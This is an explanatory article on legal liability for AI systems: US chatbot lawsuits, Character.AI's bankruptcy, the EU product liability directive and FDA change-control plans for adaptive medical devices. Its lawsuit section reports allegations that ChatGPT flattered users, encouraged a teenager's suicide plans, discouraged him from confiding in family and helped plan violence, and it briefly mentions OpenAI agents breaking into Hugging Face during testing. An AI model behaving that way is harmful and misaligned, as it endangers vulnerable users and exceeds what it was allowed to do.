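Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversation. The Raines brought claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

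The complaint argues that a safer alternative was feasible because OpenAI had already made ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted text outright, and could have done the same here. This is a clever argument because the evidence comes from the defendant's own product. The comparison isn't exact, because a refusal does little harm to a person who wants song lyrics, whereas a person in distress who gets a flat refusal may stop talking.

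OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suffered from suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use, which required parental consent and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. The complaint and the answer are both pleadings, so neither account is a court's finding.

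The argument about terms of use looks like the weakest of these. Under California law, misuse that the maker could foresee doesn't excuse a defective design, although a jury can reduce the damages for the victim's share of fault. It is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of service. The argument about his earlier illness is more serious because it concerns causation, which no rule about defects can settle.

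OpenAI uses a different defence when a user hurts someone else. In a suit over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts have long hesitated to hold a supplier liable for a customer's crime. But a chatbot company may have a written record of the user's thoughts, which a gun shop normally does not, so the strength of this defence may depend on what the user typed and what the company's monitoring detected.

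### The states' suits

Lawsuits by state attorneys general avoid several of these problems. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character Technologies on January 8, the day after the Garcia settlement became public, alleging that the company marketed a dangerous chatbot as harmless entertainment. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

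Eight U.S. states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are suing under state consumer protection laws, alleging that OpenAI misled people about safety and failed to disclose known risks. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

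A state that sues for deception doesn't have to show that a chatbot is a product, and it can usually obtain penalties without linking a death to a particular conversation. The free speech defence is also weaker, because the First Amendment doesn't protect a company's misleading claims about what it sells. But the state has to prove that what the company told the public was false or left out something important. A case against a dangerous chatbot that was honestly advertised would be harder to win, although these laws often ban unfair practices too.

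OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. It also said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The states have some reason to expect a settlement. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. But some of the states' demands go well beyond what consumer law usually covers. Xinhua reports that they include limits on developing self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order would amount to an advance approval requirement, and a case about deceptive marketing would be a strange place for a judge to impose one.

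### One design and many claims

OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a medication-reduction schedule allegedly drawn up by ChatGPT. A Florida pastor had already sued over medical advice that he said made him delay treatment for a blood clot.

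A shared design helps plaintiffs who sue over the same chatbot. Internal emails and test results that one family obtains may be useful to the next, and an expert who has studied the model can testify about it in many cases. American courts can also stop a company from rearguing an issue that it has fully litigated and lost, even against a new plaintiff. But a win doesn't bind plaintiffs who weren't part of the earlier case, so the company may have to defend the same issue again.

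The shared design also concentrates the losses. A company that can pay $200 million might face 100 claims of $5 million each, each with a 20% chance of success. If the results are independent, the company will lose about 20 cases and pay about $100 million, and it will almost never lose more than the 40 it can afford. If all the claims instead depend on a single question about the design, there is an 80% chance that the company pays nothing and a 20% chance that it owes $500 million, of which it can pay $200 million. The average amount owed is still $100 million, but the average payment falls to $40 million, and each winning claimant collects 40 cents on the dollar.

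Correlated failure creates the problem Shavell described, in which a firm can't pay all the damages it owes. Real chatbot claims fall somewhere between correlated and independent failures. All users share the same design, but each had a different history and a different conversation, so causation has to be proved one person at a time. This protects the company from losing everything at once, and it also makes each claim more expensive to bring.

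### What claimants can collect from Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. The company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

The lawsuits were only part of Character.ai's trouble, and perhaps the smaller part, since its finances could have caused it to fail without them. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported from the chief executive's declaration that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

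For an injured person, the cause of the bankruptcy matters less than the assets that remain. Two buyers won the auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement, put the winning bid for the platform at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The platform bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both sales need the court's approval, and the judge set a hearing for December 7 and 8.

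AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the company estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. An early estimate may be of little use for judging injury claims that no court has valued. People with such claims normally rank alongside other unsecured creditors, behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The filing also puts private suits against the company on hold. States may continue to enforce their laws, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy.

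Claimants also can't count on recovering money from the app's new owner. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows. Bankruptcy courts approve such terms because buyers pay more for assets without old debts attached, which leaves more for creditors. Even so, the same characters can keep talking to users while the people they allegedly harmed share a fixed sum.

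A richer defendant can change this. Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the startup in 2024, rehired its founders, and was a party to the January settlements. The court's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case may have helped the family more than its decision to call the app a product. Other plaintiffs won't always be able to sue a richer company alongside the one that harmed them.

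The attorneys general have used the bankruptcy to ask for things other than money. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a large group of them told the court two days after the filing that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the judge should pause the sale until it is clear whether the company had a legal right to the data behind its models. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer.

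### Bills that would make AI a product

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. Developers could be liable for defective design, for failing to provide warnings or for breaking an express promise about the product. The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and injured people could bring claims. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The suits described above all rely on older law.

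The bill names AI specifically but would mostly apply familiar product law to it. Plaintiffs would no longer have to argue that AI is a product, and the answer would no longer vary between states. A technology-neutral amendment declaring all software a product would do the same without having to define AI, much as the Australian Treasury proposed to update its list of goods.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The state also passed an AI-specific law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured users sue.

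Neither the federal bill nor the California laws can settle whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, because the Constitution overrides both. A statute also can't make an insolvent developer pay damages unless it requires insurance or reserves before the harm occurs.

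## The European Union's product liability directive

American judges are still deciding, one case at a time, whether a chatbot is a product. European lawmakers settled the question by counting all software as a product in their new product liability law. The law applies to products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. Like the law it replaces, it is a directive, so each of the 27 member states has to write it into national law.

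### The 1985 directive and the moment of sale

The old law, *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1985), is highly technology-neutral. It imposes strict liability for damage caused by a defective product, meaning one that lacks "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". The same wording has covered toasters, hip implants and cars for about forty years.

The directive suited software less well because it defined products as movables, plus electricity. A program inside a washing machine was part of the machine, but lawyers never agreed on whether a downloaded program was a product. In 2021 the EU's top court added to the doubt in *Krone*, a case about an Austrian newspaper whose health column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held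 that bad advice doesn't make the newspaper a defective product.

Timing was a bigger problem for adaptive systems. A court had to consider when the producer put the product into circulation, and the producer escaped liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen later. That makes sense for a kettle, whose maker can't control what the owner does with it over ten years. But a maker who sent out a faulty update could use the same defence, arguing that the product was fine when sold. A claimant could reply that the update was a new product with its own date, but would first have to persuade the court that software is a product.

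The opacity of AI systems made this worse, because the injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, and the directive gave them no right to see the maker's documents.

It is hard to tell how often these gaps have kept people from being compensated. The lawmakers who replaced the directive still called it "effective and important". They cited legal uncertainty and claimants' difficulty gathering evidence, but no specific AI claim that had failed. They were largely fixing the law in advance, which is defensible because products stay in use for years and the applicable rules depend on when a product reached the market.

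### Which new rules mention AI

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the old test of defectiveness and the principle of strict liability. It mentions AI only in its recitals, not in any of its 24 articles. The recitals are numbered explanations before the articles, and they guide judges but can't override the articles. The final draft, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024), mentions AI in four of its 64 recitals.

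| Rule | What triggers it | What the recitals add |
|---|---|---|
| Software is a product (Article 4) | Being software | AI systems are an example of software |
| Learning ability bears on defectiveness (Article 7) | Ability to learn or gain features after sale | No mention of AI |
| Defendant must disclose evidence (Article 9) | A plausible claim | No mention of AI |
| Court presumes a defect or a causal link (Article 10) | Excessive difficulty of proof, among other things | Machine learning is an example of complexity |
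| Maker answers for later software defects (Article 11) | The maker's continuing control | Machine-learning algorithms are an example |
| Whoever substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer (Article 8) | A change that affects the risk | An AI system's learning can amount to such a change |

The duty to disclose evidence applies to any product. The definition of a product names one technology, software, which includes far more than AI. The other four rules are property-based or nearly so, and an ordinary program with the same property would also trigger them.

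### Software, and what software tells people

Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Anyone who develops it, or sells it under their own name, is a manufacturer. A company that builds an app on someone else's general-purpose model is therefore liable for the whole app. If the model itself was defective, its developer can also be liable, as the maker of a component, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

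The directive exempts free and open-source software if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business. An app offered at no charge doesn't qualify if it collects personal data to make money.

The boundary between software and information is much less clear. According to the recitals, information is not a product, and liability should not extend to the content of media files or e-books. Suppose a chatbot recommends applying horseradish for two hours. The maker will argue that this is information, like the newspaper column in *Krone*. The claimant will argue that dangerous advice is a malfunction here because the software composed it, whereas a person wrote the column. The claimant's argument looks stronger, because the recital is about the content of files, and a chatbot's reply isn't in any file until the software produces it. No court can have ruled on this yet. The distinction between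 software and information resembles the one the Florida court drew between an app's design and its content, and it may be just as hard to apply.

### Products that change after sale

Article 7 requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features". Under the matching recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", even if nobody programmed that behaviour. The article itself is weaker, because it lists learning ability as only one of nine circumstances and doesn't specify whether it counts for or against the manufacturer. A manufacturer might argue that people expect some unpredictability from a product that learns. Judges will probably follow the recital and reject this argument, but they don't have to.

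The biggest change is that a product now stays within the manufacturer's control after sale for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, which for most apps and connected devices means until support ends. A manufacturer can still argue in its defence that a defect arose after sale, but not if the defect came from software within its control, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts also judge the product's safety as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control, rather than the moment of sale. If the manufacturer still has control on the day of an accident, courts will presumably judge the product's safety as of that day.

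The directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, but it makes them liable for harm caused by the lack of a necessary one. This gives manufacturers some reason to give up the ability to update their products. A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has arguably done so already. It can't push a fix to users' computers, so its control may end when they download the model. It would still be liable for defects that existed by then.

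Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes its manufacturer under the directive. Product safety rules define "substantial" for some goods. Where they don't, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must affect the hazard the product poses. A company that further trains an open-weight model to recommend drug doses would probably count as the manufacturer of the modified model.

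A company that further trains a model could escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. A garage that fits new brakes to a tractor can easily prove this if the steering fails. But further training often changes parameters throughout a model, so the company may be unable to identify an unaffected part.

Under the recitals, a product that is substantially changed by its maker's update or by the system's own learning counts as newly supplied on the date of the change, and the ten-year period for bringing claims starts again. A chatbot first released in 2025 would probably also move from the 1985 rules to the new ones once it had changed substantially. But a change that the maker foresaw may not count as substantial, so a vague prediction in the risk assessment that the model will "improve over time" could keep the original ten-year period running.

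### Proof when nobody can explain the system

An injured person with a plausible claim can now ask a court to make the defendant hand over relevant evidence. This is routine in American courts, but many European courts have allowed little of it. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing rules. The order must be proportionate, and judges must protect trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that outsiders can follow. Claimants against AI companies will need this because they could not interpret a file of model parameters.

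The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

Article 10 contains a further presumption for technically complex cases. If a defect or causal link is still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. According to the recitals, someone suing over an AI system need not explain how the system works or why that makes proof harder. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

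Much as under American credit law, the firm that chose an opaque model bears the consequences. A maker that can't explain its model's behavior will struggle to prove that the model wasn't defective.

Manufacturers have one fair complaint, which is that a claimant may be able to use the presumption twice, once for the defect and once for causation. Suppose a defect is 60% likely, and if there was one, it is 60% likely to have caused the injury. The claimant's full account is then only 36% likely (0.6 × 0.6), but the court could still find for the claimant if the manufacturer rebuts neither presumption. Ordinary civil trials can produce the same result when judges assess each element separately, but a lower standard of proof makes it more common.

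### An insulin pump that injures its user after an update

Suppose that in February 2027 a woman in Germany buys an insulin pump that uses a trained model to set her doses. In August the maker sends out an update with a retrained model. Two weeks later her blood sugar drops dangerously during the night, and she faints and breaks her hip.

Under the 1985 rules, the maker could show that the pump was safe in February and that the defect arrived with the update. Unless a court treated the update as a separate product, she would have to sue for negligence. Her claim under the new rules would go like this:

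1. **Product and damage.** The pump and its software are both products, and a broken hip is a personal injury (Articles 4 and 6).
2. **Timing.** The maker supplied the update, so the pump was still within its control. It can't rely on the pump's having been safe in February (Article 11).
3. **Evidence.** The pump's dose record and a doctor's letter make her claim plausible. The court orders the maker to disclose its test results and both versions of the model (Article 9).
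4. **Defect.** Her expert simulates 1,000 comparable nights with each version. The old one leads to 10 dangerous drops in blood sugar and the new one to 30. Users are entitled to expect better from a medical device (Article 7).
5. **Causation.** Of the 30 drops, 10 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the update caused hers is 20 in 30, or about 67%. A court that demands near certainty might find this insufficient. But a dangerous drop in blood sugar is typical of a dosing fault, so the court presumes the link and the maker has to disprove it (Article 10).

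By the same arithmetic, the presumption stops helping when an update does not more than double the risk. If *a* is the number of dangerous nights with the old version and *b* the number with the new one, the chance that the update caused a given drop is (*b* − *a*)/*b*, which exceeds one half only if *b* is more than twice *a*. Suppose the number rises from 10 to 15 in every 1,000 nights. The chance is then one in three, and the maker could rebut the presumption by arguing that her fall probably had another cause. Among 100,000 users, such an update would cause 500 extra dangerous drops every night, but no injured user could show that theirs was probably one of the 500 unless their dose records settled the matter.

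The case is harder to prove if the pump keeps learning from its user and the model that ran that night no longer exists, because her expert then has nothing to rerun. Lawmakers wrote the presumption for complex cases to address this sort of difficulty, but she still needs enough evidence to show that a defect is likely. If the law required the pump to keep a log and it had none, the court would presume the defect for that reason alone.

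Liability also depends on who wrote the update. Volunteers have written free programs that let people with diabetes automate their own pumps. If one of those programs caused the overdose, the volunteers would normally be exempt, and the pump's maker would not be responsible for software it never agreed to. The user might have nobody to sue under the directive unless the pump itself was defective. A business that modified the pump with the same program and sold it would count as the manufacturer.

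### Money lost by a bookkeeping agent

Now suppose the faulty update goes to an AI agent, a system that acts with little human involvement. A self-employed plumber uses the agent to pay bills and keep accounts. After the update, it pays €9,000 to a fraudster who sent a fake invoice.

The agent is a product, the maker controlled the update, and the plumber could probably prove the defect and the causal link. The claim still fails because Article 6 covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The recitals exclude "pure economic loss", meaning a loss of money that doesn't result from one of these. They also exclude discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a borrower unfairly refused a loan by a model can't use the directive either.

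Small differences in what the update does would change the result:

| Effect of the faulty update | Can the plumber recover? |
|---|---|
| It pays €9,000 on a fake invoice | No, the loss is purely financial |
| It deletes the customer accounts | No, the plumber uses the data for work |
| It deletes family photos from the laptop | Yes, the cost of restoring them, if there is no free backup |
| It ruins the laptop, which the plumber also uses at home | Yes, since the plumber doesn't use it exclusively for work |
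| It causes medically recognised depression | Yes in principle, as a personal injury |

If the plumber trades through a company, the company gets nothing in any of these cases, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

The exclusion isn't specific to AI, since a plumber with a faulty ordinary payroll program would be no better off. Lawyers usually defend it on the grounds that financial losses can spread without limit from one mistake, as when a power cut closes every shop in a street, and that buyers can protect themselves by contract. But a plumber who accepts a software company's standard terms has little chance to do that. The directive bars companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people, but only for claims under the directive, so the terms may still cap what the plumber can recover for breach of contract. Banks aren't offering to cover such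 losses either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

Still, the exclusion of purely financial loss matters more for agents than for most products. A faulty bookkeeping agent mainly loses its users money, whereas a faulty kettle can burn someone. If one update costs 50,000 small businesses €2,000 each, the directive covers none of the €100 million total, and few of the businesses will find €2,000 worth a lawsuit.

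### The AI liability directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive alongside its product liability proposal. It covered negligence claims under national law, including claims against firms that use AI systems but don't make them. Claimants could have sought compensation for any kind of loss their national law recognised, including financial loss and discrimination.

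The Commission worried that victims would be unable to link a firm's carelessness to their harm, because the opacity of AI models would keep them from tracing poor testing to a particular bad output. The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also have presumed that the carelessness influenced the output if the claimant had proved the carelessness and the influence was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the harm.

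The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The proposal applied only to AI, so a firm that was equally careless with ordinary software would not have faced the same presumption. It also would have done little for the plumber, who has a contract with the agent's supplier, because it did not cover contract claims. A third party who lost money might have benefited in France, but less often in Germany, where negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss. To help such victims, lawmakers would have to change which losses the law compensates, as well as how people prove them.

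### The October 2026 debate

The European Parliament returned to the issue on October 22, 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people never call a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house, and she wanted a liability act that also covered the development and testing of AI.

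Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the Greens and Socialists seemed to be living on "a completely different planet". She thought the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, had made a similar argument at a summit in Dublin the week before. But the centre-right isn't united. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit. Uuk listed Axel Voss, a German centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal, among those who saw gaps in the law.

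The new product liability directive already covers AI that injures people or damages their homes, so Van Sparrentak's phone charger example is a poor argument for another law. The better arguments concern what the directive leaves out, such as financial loss and harm from a system that nobody has yet sold.

Kokalari's answer is also incomplete. The AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets authorities fine them, but it doesn't compensate victims. It can help them indirectly, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule may be presumed defective under Article 10 of the directive. However, as Stanciuc notes, Kokalari led Parliament's work on changes that delayed a core part of the Act, so companies can't yet breach the duties in that part.

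### Late and uneven national laws

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Hungary passed its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in summer 2026. Germany's parliament approved a law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

Other countries will be late. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the bill only on November 19. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026), the parliament's notice of that decision, gives a proposed start date of January 1, 2027. Januschewsky, who was about to release an app from Austria, found on December 4 that the Austrian parliament still had no government bill. When Reed Smith surveyed the member states in August, the Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament, while Greece,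 Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

If a state is late putting the directive into national law, the delay can decide a case, because the old law still applies and a person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. Courts must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and a victim may be able to sue the state for being late. But someone injured by a downloaded app in Austria could still have to argue about whether software is a product.

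The directive's original text applied the new rules to products supplied after December 9 and the old rules to products supplied before that date, so neither covered products supplied on December 9 itself. The EU corrected this error in May 2026.

### The development-risk defence

Lawmakers kept a defence from 1985 that could matter a great deal for AI. A maker is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the maker knew.

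Member states can drop this defence, within limits. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a tracker by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026), lists nine countries that have opted to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, some with exceptions for particular products. Finland has never allowed the defence and intends to continue without it. The same pump injury could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

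It is unclear how the defence applies to a trained model. The pump's maker could argue that no known method finds every combination of food, sleep and exercise that produces a bad dose. The injured woman could reply that enough testing would have found this one.

A 1995 German case supports her. The Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a mineral water producer after a reused glass bottle exploded. The producer might have had no way to detect the flaw in that bottle, but the danger that such bottles could burst was already known. Developers of trained models likewise know that their models sometimes fail in unexpected situations. On that reasoning, the defence should succeed only for a kind of failure that nobody had described.

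The maker's continuing control also weakens the defence. If researchers report a new kind of dosing error in June, a maker will struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered that error in its August update.

### Many claims from one update

A faulty update can injure thousands of people at once. For such cases, the old directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap could be no lower than 70 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. The new directive doesn't allow such caps.

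The directive also makes a shared fault easier to prove. According to its recitals, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The EU's top court took this approach in a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Copies of one software version are more alike than any two pacemakers, so once one claimant has proven a defect, others could have much less to prove, at least if the software doesn't learn separately from each user.

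Unlimited liability does little for victims if the manufacturer can't pay, and the directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. Member states may compensate victims of insolvent manufacturers through special schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", but they don't have to create any. The Commission must report by December 9, 2030, on how the directive is working, including whether manufacturers can get product liability insurance.

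## Medical devices that change after approval

The European directive lets an injured person sue over a faulty update, while medical device law tries to keep faulty updates from reaching patients by requiring makers to get permission before they sell. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants that permission only for the version of the device it reviewed. An adaptive system therefore causes problems under this rule before anyone is hurt, because each new version may need new permission.

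### Why a new review suits a pacemaker

American law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Software with such a purpose is generally a device whether or not it learns. Makers of most moderate-risk devices file a "510(k)" to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need full approval. A third route, De Novo, is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

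After a 510(k) clearance, the maker must file again before making any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The maker of an approved high-risk device files a supplement for a change that affects its safety or effectiveness.

Manufacturers often change pacemakers after approval. Benjamin Rome and colleagues, writing in *JAMA* in 2014, counted 77 original approvals for pacemakers and similar heart implants between 1979 and 2012, and 5,829 supplements to those approvals. The approval rule could handle this many changes because each was a separate event. An engineer proposed a new battery or lead, the company tested it, and the FDA could look at the design before any patient received it.

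A model that its maker retrains every month doesn't fit this pattern. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers, and by then the maker would have three newer versions. The maker could file once a year, but patients would meanwhile get an older and perhaps worse model. Or it could freeze the model, as makers of early AI devices typically did. In guiding principles written with its Canadian and British counterparts, the FDA acknowledged that its requirements "may not always coincide with the rapid pace" of machine learning.

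The technology-neutral rule protected patients from bad updates, but it also delayed good ones. Ordinary software raises the same problem in a milder form, since many bug fixes are too minor to need a new review. Retraining is harder to treat as minor because it can change how often the device is right, which is what the FDA originally assessed.

### The predetermined change control plan

The FDA's solution is to review some changes in advance. A maker can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application, and if the agency authorises the plan, the maker can later release the changes described there without filing again. The agency proposed this in 2019 and authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. Congress gave the plans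 an explicit legal basis only in December 2022.

The statute, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, takes up about a page of the U.S. Code. Two of its conditions prevent obvious abuses:

- The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it.
- A competitor that wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, and not with one that the maker later changed under the plan.

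The FDA may also require the maker to meet performance standards for each change and to notify people if the device stops working as intended.

Section 515C applies to planned changes that would otherwise need a new review, and it doesn't mention AI or even software. This makes it a property-based rule, which the maker of an ordinary insulin pump could use to plan a switch to a new sensor. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft, offers advice for devices in general. The more detailed guidance is specific to AI, but it isn't binding. International regulators chose a different scope in 2026, publishing guidance that covers plans for software but not for other devices, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

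The current AI guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It asks for the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version, which explains them as follows:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, and states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every user will get the same version.
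2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The protocol includes the pass marks for each test.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

If a new version fails its test and the maker can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and not release that version. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA may treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure. The agency will also consider plans for models that retrain themselves, though it warns that these are more complex and prefers that the retraining stay within fixed boundaries.

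### A retinal screening model

Suppose the FDA clears a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, is also 90%. If a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, the model will flag 90 of those 100, miss 10, and wrongly flag 90 of the other 900.

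The maker's plan lets it retrain the model on new photographs of the same kind of patient, taken with any camera that meets a minimum resolution. It must test each version on people whose photographs the developers have never seen, and a panel of three specialists decides which of them have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 90%. (A real plan would also allow for chance in the results.)

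| Retrained version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Can the maker release it under the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from more photographs | 93% | 91% | Yes |
| Works with a new camera that meets the minimum | 91% | 90% | Yes |
| Flags more borderline cases | 96% | 84% | No, specificity is too low |
| Passes a test judged by one specialist | 94% | 93% | No, the plan required three |
| Also detects glaucoma | 92% | 91% | No, this is a new use |
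| Lets patients screen themselves at home | 92% | 91% | No, patients bring new risks |

The version that flags more borderline cases might still be a better product. In the same clinic, it would miss 4 people instead of 10 and give 144 false alarms instead of 90, which some doctors would accept. But a maker can raise the sensitivity of almost any screening model just by making it flag more people, so a pass mark for sensitivity alone would be nearly useless. If the maker wants to reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, it has to include that change in the plan and let the FDA judge it.

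The last three versions follow hypothetical cases in the FDA's 2024 guidance. In one, a maker of ventilator software carries out a planned retraining but has to use a different standard for the right answer, so it needs a new review. In another, a retrained hospital monitor can predict a patient's collapse, while the original could only detect the onset. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission, however useful it is, because nobody had planned how to test it.

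### How an average hides a decline

All of these pass marks are averages. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people with the disease in the test also have cataracts, which make their photographs cloudy:

| People with the disease | Original model finds | Retrained model finds |
|---|---|---|
| 900 without cataracts | 810 (90%) | 837 (93%) |
| 100 with cataracts | 90 (90%) | 75 (75%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 912 (91.2%) |

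The retrained model passes with a better score than the original, although it misses 25 of the people with cataracts and the original missed 10. The smaller a group is, the further its results can fall before the average drops. If the group makes up a share *w* of the patients, each one-point gain among the others can offset a fall of (1 − *w*)/*w* points in the group, which is nine points when the group is a tenth of the patients.

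A maker can prevent this by setting a separate pass mark for each group. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks makers which high-risk groups need their own evaluation and how they will notice a decline in any of those groups after release, but it doesn't set a minimum for every group. That is reasonable for guidance covering everything from feeding tubes to skin lesions, but it means a group's protection depends on whether the maker or an FDA reviewer thought of that group in advance.

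Separate pass marks also need enough patients in each group. If only 20 people in the test have both conditions and a model finds 16 of them, its measured sensitivity in that group is 80%. A model whose true sensitivity was still 90% would find 16 or fewer about 13% of the time, so the test can't reliably distinguish a real decline from chance.

Retraining adds two problems that a one-time approval doesn't have:

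- **Creeping decline.** If each version may be two points worse than the one before, five updates can take sensitivity from 90% to 80% without ever failing a test. The guidance therefore asks makers to compare each new version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor.
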